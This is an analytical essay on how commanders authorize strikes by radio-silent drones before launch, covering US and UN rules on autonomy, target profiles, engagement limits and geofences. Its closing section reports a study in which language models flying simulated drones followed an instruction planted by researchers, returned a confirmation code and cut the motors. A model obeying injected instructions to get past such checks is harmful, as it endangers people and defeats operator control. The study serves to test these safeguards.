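# Human Control Before Launch: Planning and Authorizing Strikes by Radio-Silent Uncrewed Aircraft

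## Why radio silence moves the human decision to before launch

For most of their history, armed uncrewed aircraft have flown by remote control. A radio link carries video and sensor data to a crew on the ground, who study it and send commands back. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer from a Washington think tank, could still describe drones as having a person in control of any weapons use at all times. That control requires a link that works in both directions. Some missions are planned without one, so people must decide on the use of force before the aircraft goes silent, which in practice usually means before takeoff.

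### Silence in one direction

Anyone in range with a suitable antenna can detect a radio signal and estimate the direction it came from. Two or more such estimates from different places give the transmitter's rough position, even if the message is encrypted. Radar can be located the same way because it sends out radio pulses and waits for the echoes. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

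Militaries respond with emissions control, which means limiting an aircraft's radio and radar transmissions to make it harder to detect. Narrow beams and short bursts reduce the risk of detection but do not eliminate it. The aircraft goes completely silent for the parts of a flight where the commander will not accept the remaining risk.

To ask for permission to fire, an aircraft that has detected a possible target must radio a picture or description to a person, who looks at it, thinks and replies. The aircraft would have to send that request near the target, where being discovered may do the most harm. Radio silence rules out the request itself, so a faster link or a more attentive officer would not help.

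A radio-silent aircraft may still receive navigation signals and one-way messages, because a receiver emits very little compared with a transmitter. Those messages may include an order to turn back, if the planners have provided for one. The sender gets no acknowledgement and no sensor data from the aircraft.

Most public discussion of weapons cut off from their operators concerns jamming, which differs from planned radio silence. Jamming drowns out signals at a receiver, so a jammed aircraft may be unable to pick up its crew's commands, whereas an aircraft under emissions control may still receive them but must not answer. The enemy causes jamming, and a crew may not know beforehand when it will start. Planners schedule radio silence and know the minute it begins, so nobody can afterwards treat the missing human answer as a malfunction.

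That leaves pre-launch authorization, in which a commander decides before take-off that the aircraft may use force within stated limits without further approval. These limits cover targets, area, time, weapons and conditions, and together they make up the engagement envelope.

### Autonomy and the loop

Writers on these weapons use two vocabularies, often interchangeably, although one concerns who picks the target and the other concerns who can intervene.

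The US Department of Defense sorts weapons mainly by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means choosing which object to attack, and engaging it means attacking it. If a pilot selects an aircraft and fires a missile that chases it, the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering.

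The other vocabulary describes a loop of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person supervises and can step in. A weapon is off the loop when people can neither direct nor stop it after launch. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can move between these arrangements. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could track.

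Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the term "loop" because it suggests a continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons do not have. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile fired where communications have failed. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its seeker looks for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can override it after launch. In his view, the commander's and operator's decisions supply the human judgement, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

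He is right that people have long fired weapons they could not call back. But an air-to-air missile flies for minutes at most, and the pilot who fires it has usually just looked at the situation. The same argument is much harder to make for an aircraft that flies silently for hours, because far more can change between the decision and the strike.

Radio silence rules out a human in the loop. It also rules out a human on the loop in any full sense, because people cannot supervise an aircraft that sends them no information. If the aircraft can still receive a recall order, people can stop it without seeing what it is doing, so it is not quite off the loop. If it cannot receive one, it is off the loop. Being off the loop does not make an aircraft autonomous. A cruise missile with no data link that flies to coordinates a person entered is off the loop from launch, but it does not select its target.

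### "Meaningful human control" and the words that replaced it

The control people fear losing is best known as "meaningful human control", a contested standard that people must control the use of force in substance and not only in form. The phrase comes from Richard Moyes and Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. According to Horowitz and Scharre, Article 36 first used the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of the first UN talks on autonomous weapons.

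The phrase came into wide use before anyone had settled on a definition. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without one it could end up as "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and they found that its users already disagreed about what it meant. Some meant a principle of design and use that helps a weapon comply with the existing law of war, while others meant an additional rule, under which a weapon could be unlawful even if it met every existing one. The US government has consistently opposed the phrase. Horowitz explains that the government objects because the phrase implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons already in service do not meet.

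Recent UN drafts have used other words. They come from a Group of Governmental Experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In an August 2026 working paper, ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross described the requirement simply as "human judgement and control".

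At the last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, delegations disagreed over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement", according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21). Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted the first version. They worried that in the second, "human" no longer modifies "control", which leaves room for a machine to exercise control without human involvement. Delegations appear to have chosen the second version. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, spoke of "such control and human judgment" when he presented the adopted report a week later, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

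The distinction between judgement and control matters for a silent aircraft. Pakistan proposed in 2025 that judgement means answering the legal questions, such as whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Under its proposal, control is the practical power to act on the answers by starting an attack, halting one under way, or changing its method or target. Control also includes setting limits on the weapon's area, duration and target characteristics. A commander who authorizes a silent mission can still set all of these limits, but cannot change the target in flight and can halt the attack only if the aircraft can receive an order.

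States that accepted the same text read it differently. Before the adoption, Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript of the session, that references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It said the text leaves room for autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorized, which is close to a description of pre-launch authorization. A week later, Austria told the meeting that humans must always remain in control. The wording does not bind anyone yet. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference in November ended in a watered-down agreement that left open whether any future rules will be legally binding.

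### One mission in three versions

An invented mission makes these distinctions easier to test. All its events fall within one night.

| Time | Event | Interval to 02:30 |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | A sensor takes the last image of the target | 4 h 30 min (information age) |
| 23:00 | The commander authorizes the attack | 3 h 30 min (decision age) |
| 23:30 | The aircraft takes off | 3 h |
| 00:00 | Radio silence begins | 2 h 30 min (silence) |
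| 02:30 | The time window opens and the aircraft may attack | 0 |
| 02:50 | The time window closes and permission lapses | – |

Information age is the time from the last target observation used in the decision to the strike. Decision age is the time from the human authorization to the strike. The table gives both for a strike at the first permitted moment. A strike in the last minute of the window would add nearly twenty minutes to each.

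Radio silence accounts for only part of each figure. The image was already an hour old when the commander relied on it. Another hour passed between the authorization and midnight, during which the staff could have checked the target again or sent the aircraft a changed decision over a two-way link. After midnight, no new decision can reach an aircraft that cannot receive messages. Even if the staff had re-imaged the target and renewed the authorization just before midnight, neither age could have fallen below two and a half hours.

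The clock is the same in all three versions of the mission. They differ in what the commander authorizes at 23:00.

In version A, the aircraft strikes a fixed building at set coordinates. People have already chosen the building, so the software only has to determine where the aircraft is, whether the strike window is open and whether the aircraft has reached the release point. The building will still be where it was at 22:00, but who is inside may well have changed, and the software is not assigned to check that.

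In version B the aircraft strikes a particular group of vehicles that people saw in the 22:00 image. People have again chosen the targets, but vehicles move, so the software has to find the group by matching what the aircraft's sensors detect at 02:30 with the image. Just Security gives an example of how this can go wrong. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and according to Just Security, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement. In the invented mission the image is already ninety minutes old at take-off, and the flight takes another three hours.

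In version C the aircraft searches an area for any member of a target class, a general type of object such as air-defence radars. The commander has approved a description and a place to look. The software selects which objects to attack by comparing whatever it finds with a target profile, the sensor pattern it treats as showing that an object belongs to the class. One of those objects may have driven into the area at 01:00, an hour after the aircraft went silent. No person had seen that vehicle when the commander signed, so it has no information age. The Harpy, which searched for radar emitters, was an early weapon of roughly this kind. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia has since February 2025 used the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

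The radio is off for the same two and a half hours in all three cases, but the machine's share of the decision grows from A to C. In A it arrives at a place, in B it recognises particular objects, and in C it chooses among objects that nobody has picked out. In the Pentagon's terms, C is autonomous, while B is semi-autonomous as long as the group remains the one the operator selected. At the UN, In den Bosch drew much the same line. His 4 September record of the UN group's understanding defines a "specific group of targets" as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that can choose within a class still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even though people wrote the description of the class.

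The UN text raises a problem that the Pentagon's categories mostly avoid. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted definition, which covers any combination of weapons and components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair stressed that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The same aircraft with the same software might fly version A on Monday and version C on Tuesday. Read literally, the definition covers it on both nights, even though people chose the building on Monday. Just Security argues instead that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. That approach is more useful for judging a single mission, because the aircraft's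 capabilities are the same on both nights but the authorization differs.

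## Choosing what the aircraft may attack

The authorization at 23:00 has to describe a target in terms that the aircraft's software can apply without human help. Planners can name one object, identify a specific target group or describe a target class. Versions A, B and C of the invented mission use these three options in that order.

### An object, a group or a class

In version A, people have already decided almost everything. Someone studied the building, concluded that it was a lawful target and entered its position. If the weapon uses a camera in its last seconds of flight, the software must also identify the building in the image, and it can make a mistake and hit the house next door. The software will not catch human mistakes, so if an analyst copied down the wrong building's position, an aircraft that works perfectly will still hit the wrong building.

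Planners can also name a particular vehicle, such as one missile launcher. A position is not enough to find it, because the launcher may have moved, so the software has to recognise it again, which is hard. A sensor may well distinguish a launcher from a lorry, but two launchers of the same model look much the same, and at 22:00 the analyst identified this one mainly by its position.

Version B has the same difficulty to a greater degree because the target is a group. Suppose the 22:00 image shows six tanks along a line of trees, and the commander decides to attack them. At 02:30 the software has to determine whether the tanks it detects are the same group, which of them belong to it, and what to do if it finds only four. It can compare their number, spacing, position and type. Once the group has moved, position is little help, and number and spacing may have changed too. Only the type is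 sure to be the same. If the software accepts type alone, it is searching for any tank, as in version C.

In version C, the software determines whether to attack each object it encounters, and therefore how many attacks take place, up to the number of weapons on board. The commander has in effect agreed to attack anything in the area that fits the target description, including objects that fit it by accident. A larger area or a longer search produces more of these accidental matches.

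### How a target profile stands in for a legal category

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sensors cannot measure an object's contribution to military action, only properties such as its shape, size, heat, movement and radio emissions. A target profile therefore assumes that some pattern in those measurements matches the object's legal status closely enough to act on.

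The philosopher Nathan Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from heavy farm or construction vehicles. Its makers may call the target profile "tank", but it matches any heavy vehicle. In a stretch of desert where only armies drive, every match may well be a tank. On farmland at harvest time, when people sometimes run combines through the night, the same weapon could kill farmers. The reader of a plan therefore most needs to know which other objects match the profile and why the planners believe none of them will be there, and the target class alone does not provide this. Like the rest of the plan, that belief becomes less reliable with time, since a road with no diggers on it at 22:00 may have a repair crew at work by 02:30.

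The reliability of a target profile depends a great deal on what it measures, and two Israeli weapons show how much this can vary. Before launching a Harpy, the crew loads a library of radar signals. The drone flies to an area and circles there, comparing each signal it receives with the library, and dives at the source when one matches. It never has to transmit to find a target, so it suits emissions control well.

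The SPICE-250 is a glide bomb that finds targets with a camera. Its maker, Rafael, trains the bomb's software in advance to recognize types of target. The aircrew choose a target type and release the bomb towards the target area. Near the end of the flight, the software searches the camera picture for an object of that type. A crew member can supervise over a data link, or the bomb can finish the attack alone.

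A radar emission is better evidence of a military target than a camera image. Few civilian objects give off a signal like that of a missile-guidance radar, but many look roughly like a military vehicle when filmed from above at night. However, a radar crew can end the match by switching the radar off. A match also shows only that a radar of the right type is transmitting, not whether it stands in an empty field or on the roof of a hospital.

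The Harpy's library is also easier to review, because an officer can read the list of radar types and check it for mistaken entries. Trained image-recognition software contains no such list. Its makers can show the training pictures and test scores, but they may be unable to explain which features of a picture the software depends on. This makes it harder to satisfy the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires technology and data that the staff concerned can inspect, audit and explain. With learned images, the commander at 23:00 is relying on test results, so the test conditions matter more than the name of the class.

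The directive requires testing under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. With a radio-silent aircraft, engineers can make that correction only for the next flight. If the software starts identifying harvesters as targets at 02:31, nobody will know until after 02:50, and they may not find out even then.

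Even a perfect target profile would not prevent every error, because an object's appearance does not reveal every relevant fact about it. A tank still matches the profile when its crew is trying to surrender or when friendly troops have just captured it, and in many wars both sides use the same models anyway. Striking an inflatable decoy is less serious legally, but it uses up the weapon.

### Allowing only targets that are military by nature

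In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, for instance to objects that are military objectives by nature. Tanks, warships and missile-guidance radars qualify because they are built for fighting and hardly anyone outside the armed forces uses them. A bridge, by contrast, becomes a military objective through its location or use, and a school becomes one when soldiers move into it.

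Limiting target profiles to objects that are military by nature makes sense because, within the legal category, these are the objects that appearance best identifies. An object's nature usually shows in its shape or emissions, but its use often doesn't. A camera can recognise a school, but it takes other information to know who is sleeping inside. The restriction would not fix the problem with Wood's weapon. The commander's order could list only tanks, which are military by nature, and the software would still match the combine. To be effective, the rule has to apply to everything the profile matches in practice as well as to the words in the order.

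The military objection is that the rule gives up lawful targets. Forces fight from pickup trucks mounted with machine guns, keep ammunition in ordinary warehouses and fire rockets from commercial lorries. All of these can become military objectives through their use, and existing law allows attacks on them when they do. An opponent who knew of the rule could also escape autonomous attack by switching to civilian vehicles, which would put civilian drivers in more danger.

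Much of this loss disappears when people pick the target themselves. The Red Cross is concerned with weapons that choose targets by matching a profile, so a commander could still send the aircraft to one particular warehouse, as in version A. The rule prohibits an unsupervised search for warehouses or pickups in general. Few commanders should want such a search, because any profile for an armed pickup is likely to match some unarmed ones. The remaining loss is limited to improvised launchers that move too often for anyone to pick them out before take-off, which silent aircraft would have to leave to other weapons.

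### When a group scatters

US policy has no such restriction for strike weapons. It depends mainly on whether an operator selected the target, so the definition of a specific target group matters a great deal. The Department of Defense defines one as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Its glossary excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as a particular model of tank.

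That last sentence plainly makes a description like "any armored vehicle" too broad under the glossary. Noah Tan overlooks it when he suggests in Just Security that such a description might be too broad. He is right in his main complaint, that the Pentagon has not explained how tightly bound a group must be. His example of a tank formation that scatters while the drones are on their way shows why this matters, and the six tanks of version B can illustrate it.

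If the six tanks have driven two kilometres and stopped in much the same order, the software can reasonably treat them as the same group. If they have split up, the aircraft may find single tanks hidden under trees across the search area. Each is probably one of the six if no other unit has come near, but many are not if a second tank company arrived at 01:00. A tank from the second company might be a lawful target, but no person has selected it, and it might belong to the commander's own side.

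In both cases, the aircraft's sensors may show the same thing, a tank of the right model inside the permitted area. A person with a recent overhead image could probably tell the cases apart, but the aircraft cannot request such an image while it is radio-silent. Tan doubts that the aircraft should hunt for single tanks under these conditions, even within a fixed search area.

A counterargument is that the commander selected six particular tanks, and they remain the same tanks after they drive apart. If a sensor had tracked each one continuously from 22:00, the aircraft could attack all six as selected targets even after they scattered. Without continuous tracking, there must be some other way to identify each tank at the time of the strike as one of those in the image. In Tan's case, the gap between image and strike is twenty minutes, in which a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers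 ten kilometres. In the invented mission, it is four and a half hours, or 135 kilometres at the same speed. With no tracking in between, the aircraft has only the model of tank and the outline of the area to go on at 02:30, and the glossary states explicitly that being the same model does not make tanks a group.

One provision in the directive makes it easier to claim that version B is semi-autonomous. That category includes homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets in its "acquisition basket", the area of ground or sky it can search when it switches on. This was a sensible way to classify a missile with a short flight, because the crew has just seen the target and little else can enter the basket in a minute or two. But the provision sets no minimum probability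 and no maximum flight time. A planner could argue that the staff had done what they could to maximize the probability, even if that did very little to ensure that the seeker would find only the selected targets after four and a half hours.

A commander who authorizes version B, the attack on six particular tanks, also authorizes a search for any tank in the area unless the authorization includes a condition that prevents it. The authorization could require, for example, that the aircraft find at least five tanks within a few hundred metres of one another, close to where the image showed them, and otherwise end the mission without attacking. An opponent could then defeat the mission by dispersing the tanks.

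### The lost-communications rule

The Department of Defense used to have a rule for almost exactly this situation. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the directive, required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The operator could select an individual target or a specific target group. An aircraft that lost its link could therefore still complete version A or B, but it could not switch to version C.

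Although the wording suggests an accidental loss of the link, the rule would have had nearly the same effect during planned radio silence, because it governed how engineers built the weapon. A weapon built never to pick new targets when the link failed would not pick them when the crew switched off the transmitter either. To let it pick new targets during planned silence, someone would have had to add a separate mode, and using that mode to choose them would have made the weapon autonomous.

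The rule applied only to weapons that the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous, so it did not forbid version C altogether. Senior officials could approve an autonomous weapon under the same directive. The rule stopped an uncrewed aircraft from entering service as semi-autonomous and then choosing its own targets once it was out of contact.

The 2023 directive does not contain the rule, so a plan that cites the rule relies on a superseded document. The Department of Defense replaced the rule with a shorter provision about semi-autonomous weapons that lack "any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" as autonomous ones. Under a separate provision, a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or obtain more input from an operator. A radio-silent aircraft cannot obtain that input, so it must stop. The directive mentions lost contact in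 its glossary, which lists "communications degradation" among many possible causes of failure, along with jamming, decoys and human error. The department wants designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Lawfare judged the 2023 version not very different in substance from the 2012 original, which is mostly fair for this rule too. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, so an aircraft designed to choose new targets during radio silence is still autonomous by definition. But the 2012 version also required engineers to ensure that the weapon did not select new targets after losing contact. The current provision drops that requirement and depends instead on the intended modes of operation, and intent is harder to test than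 software.

A dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in the Libyan war shows how a weapon's use can differ from what its maker intended. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use, without a data link to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes. A reviewer applying the 2012 wording could have started with what the drone was able to do once the link was gone, but under the 2023 wording the reviewer would first have to determine what the maker or buyer intended.

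### Senior review and the temptation to say "group"

The label determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

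Before development, they must verify that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that the design lets commanders exercise judgement, and that plans exist to test the weapon against a realistic opponent. Before fielding, they need the results of those tests, evidence that operators understand the weapon's limits, and a legal review. An approved weapon must go through the whole process again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment or intended targets take it outside the earlier approval. Enabling a radar-hunting aircraft to attack lorries would surely require a new review, though adding a few similar radars to its target library might not.

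The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this review.

| Exempt from senior review | Does a silent strike aircraft qualify? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode | Yes, if people intend it only for missions like A and B |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attack | No, it is on the offensive and nobody is supervising it |
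| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No, for the same reasons |
| Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some electronic attack | No, if it carries a warhead |

So a programme office can avoid the review of a silent strike aircraft only by presenting the aircraft as semi-autonomous. That description is accurate for version A. It is false for a weapon that searches for target classes, but the office can make it sound true by describing the class as a group. "All air-defence radars of this model" fails under the glossary, while "the air-defence group in the northern valley" sounds more acceptable and may refer to the same radars. The second phrase describes a real selection if an analyst has picked out five radars in an image, but it describes a target class and an area if it means whatever radars are in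 the valley at 02:30. Anyone checking which meaning applies needs the image and a count, because the phrase is the same in both cases.

The way the Pentagon sorts weapons does little to counter the temptation. The military department that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review if review is necessary. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether it is, but only when a department asks. However, acquisition rules must require a written record, which later investigators can read, of any decision that a weapon is exempt, made before development and again before fielding. Commanders must also not use or modify a weapon beyond the exemptions unless senior officials have specifically approved it. If an aircraft entered service for missions like A and B, a staff officer cannot lawfully, under US policy, have it fly version C just by loading a different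 mission file.

The directive also covers an aircraft that can switch between version A and version C. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review, whichever mode its crews use more often, so a promise to use only the semi-autonomous mode does not avoid it. Cases are harder to judge when a weapon has the autonomous capability but its makers say they do not intend anyone to use it. Just Security points to Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack among themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack. Whether such a drone has an "intended" autonomous mode depends on plans and marketing as much as engineering. Radio silence would force an answer, because it would remove the operator's approval and leave the rest of the arrangement in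 place.

The directive determines who must approve an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't ban any weapon for being autonomous. The same article therefore overstates the restriction when it reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive even the approval requirement. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from any such waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another part of the directive still makes the military departments responsible for legal reviews.

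Senior review is also limited because it approves a type of weapon for a range of uses, perhaps years before any mission. The under secretaries will never see the northern valley or learn whether farmers work there at night. An approved weapon can still be wrong for a particular place, and on the night of the mission only the commander and the staff can notice this.

### The revision of 2026

These rules may soon change, or may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. One may still exist, since the department does not have to release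 everything it issues, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex on the same timetable. For now, the January 2023 text is the latest version that outsiders can check a plan against.

The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster and does not mention target groups or lost communications. But the updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which requires AI systems to be "controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor an aircraft in radio silence, so if the Pentagon applied that definition to every minute of a flight, no silent aircraft that relied on AI could attack anything, even a building that a person had chosen. The Pentagon will more likely consider a weapon controllable if its design lets operators monitor it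 whenever the radio is on. The requirement would then have no effect during radio silence.

The directive's central standard is similarly vague. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit, since a profile that is good enough for Wood's anti-tank weapon in the desert would be reckless among farms. But a standard that depends on circumstances only constrains anyone if someone has to write down the circumstances and defend the conclusion. For version C, that would mean explaining why the profile is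 reliable enough for the area and night of the strike.

Tan wants the update to spell out the limits of a specific target group. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system. This matters for silent missions because the directive already lets software point out possible targets to an operator without making the weapon autonomous. If a program found the six tanks in the 22:00 image and the commander accepted its suggestion, the tanks would still count under the definition as targets that a person selected, whether the commander studied the image for ten minutes or ten seconds.

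Congress may settle some of this by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft tries to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. An aircraft in radio silence can keep records, but they are useful only if someone recovers them. People can also intervene if the aircraft can receive a recall order. It cannot send monitoring data while silent. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it probably did not mean to rule out silent missions,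 and it would help if the final text made that clear.

The draft would also write the review process into statute and have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work against opponents who adapt. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which makes the testing requirement look weaker. Still, removing a statutory review would take an act of Congress, whereas the lost-communications rule disappeared when the deputy secretary of defense signed a new version of the directive.

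## Setting where and when it may attack

A target description that works in one valley may be reckless to use in the next, so the authorization also has to specify where and when the aircraft may attack, and how many times. The farther a weapon can travel and the longer it operates, the more its surroundings can change and the harder its effects are to predict, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross.

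Wood (2026) argues that limits on time and place can keep a weapon away from whatever it would misidentify. Commanders could keep the anti-tank weapon in his example out of farming areas or send it only at night, although a night-time limit may protect nobody during the harvest.

### The parts of the envelope

Suppose that in version C of the invented mission the commander approves a search of the northern valley for one type of air-defence vehicle. The limits might look like this.

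| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Flying area | A corridor to the valley and back, and a circle of 15 km radius around the valley's centre |
| Attack area | A circle of 5 km radius around the same centre |
| Excluded area | Everything within 500 m of the valley's hospital |
| Time window | 02:30 to 02:50 |
| Expiry | After 02:50 the mission file permits no attack, on this night or any other |
| Cap | Two attacks |

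A geofence is a boundary stored in the aircraft's software, and this plan needs one for flying and another for attacking. The flying fence might keep the aircraft out of neutral airspace or away from friendly air defences. The attack fence marks where its weapons may land. If the aircraft has to pass over a town to reach the valley, a single fence would also allow it to attack the town.

The attack fence has to apply to the target's position, because a glide bomb can land kilometres from where the aircraft releases it. An aircraft inside the fence can therefore hit something outside it. The excluded area also has to allow for blast and fragments, which is one reason Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know the type and number of munitions an attack can deliver.

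Time limits can be similarly ambiguous. If permission ends at 02:50 and the aircraft releases a bomb at 02:49 that glides for two minutes, the bomb lands after the permission has lapsed. The plan should state whether the limit applies to release or impact.

The plan should also give the window as a date and clock time. Wood mentions a weapon that deactivates itself an hour after launch, which works well if the launch is on schedule. But if the window in the invented mission opened "three hours after take-off" and a fault kept the aircraft on the ground until 01:30, it would attack from 04:30, relying on an image six and a half hours old. With a window in clock time, the same delay would cancel the attack. Clock time is also easy to enforce, since even a watch that runs fast by a second a day gains only about a tenth of a second in two and a half hours.

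The cap limits the damage if the target profile turns out to be wrong. But it applies to each aircraft separately, so four silent aircraft with a cap of two could make eight attacks. Several might attack the same vehicle because they cannot tell one another what they have hit. The commander has to authorize the total or give each aircraft its own part of the valley. Wood also points to physical limits such as range and payload, which hold even if the software fails. Loading only two bombs is therefore the surest way to cap the mission at two attacks.

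### Keeping the aircraft inside the fence

The software enforces a fence by comparing it with the aircraft's estimated position, which can be wrong. A silent aircraft can still receive satellite navigation signals, which are normally accurate to within metres, but an opponent can jam or fake them. Without these signals, the aircraft relies on inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up measured accelerations and turns, so small measurement errors also accumulate.

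For example, a navigation system might drift by 1 nautical mile an hour, a common rule of thumb for aircraft. After two and a half hours of silence without correction, its position estimate may be off by 2.5 nautical miles, or about 4.6 km. If the attack area has a radius of 5 km, the aircraft is certain to be inside it only when its estimated position is within about 0.4 km of the centre, a zone that covers about half of one per cent of the area. If the system drifted a tenth faster, no estimated position would guarantee that the aircraft was inside the area. The error also carries over to the target, because the software calculates the target's position from the aircraft's own.

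Excluded areas have to grow by the same margin. To protect everything within 500 m of the hospital, the software would have to exclude everything within 5.1 km of it. If the hospital stood at the centre of the attack area, the aircraft could not attack anywhere.

Planners can reduce the error by having the aircraft correct its position in flight. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile compares the ground below with stored contour maps and, near the target, compares camera images with a stored picture. The contour method uses a radar altimeter, which transmits, so strict emissions control may rule it out. A camera transmits nothing, but it needs a clear view of the ground. If the aircraft in the illustration corrected its position at 02:00, the drift by 02:30 would be less than 1 km, and the zone of certainty would have a radius of about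 4 km. The plan could therefore allow an attack only if the aircraft has recently corrected its position.

The fence must also hold when other software on the aircraft goes wrong. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested this by having large language models, the software behind chatbots, fly simulated versions of ordinary, unarmed drones. The models sent commands to a separate server program, which checked each one against a geofence before passing it to the autopilot. The models could not change the fence.

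In one mission, the model was instructed to fly to a point 50 km away, outside the geofence. Each of eleven models was tested on it five times with each of two autopilots, for a total of 110 trials. The model declined the order in 48 trials and the server rejected the command in the other 62, so no aircraft left the permitted zone. When the researchers ran the same mission through another server with no geofence, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

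A different safeguard in the same experiment failed. The server required the model to confirm dangerous commands by sending back a one-time code. Some models that were following a malicious instruction planted by the researchers returned the code and cut the motors. This suggests that a strike aircraft's limits should be in a separate program that the target-recognition software cannot change or override.

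The models were also poor at keeping time. Ramos Silva and Burke asked them to hover for about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that. About half ended the hover in under eight seconds. A language model has no clock of its own, so a strike aircraft that used a language model would still need an ordinary timer to enforce the time window for attack.

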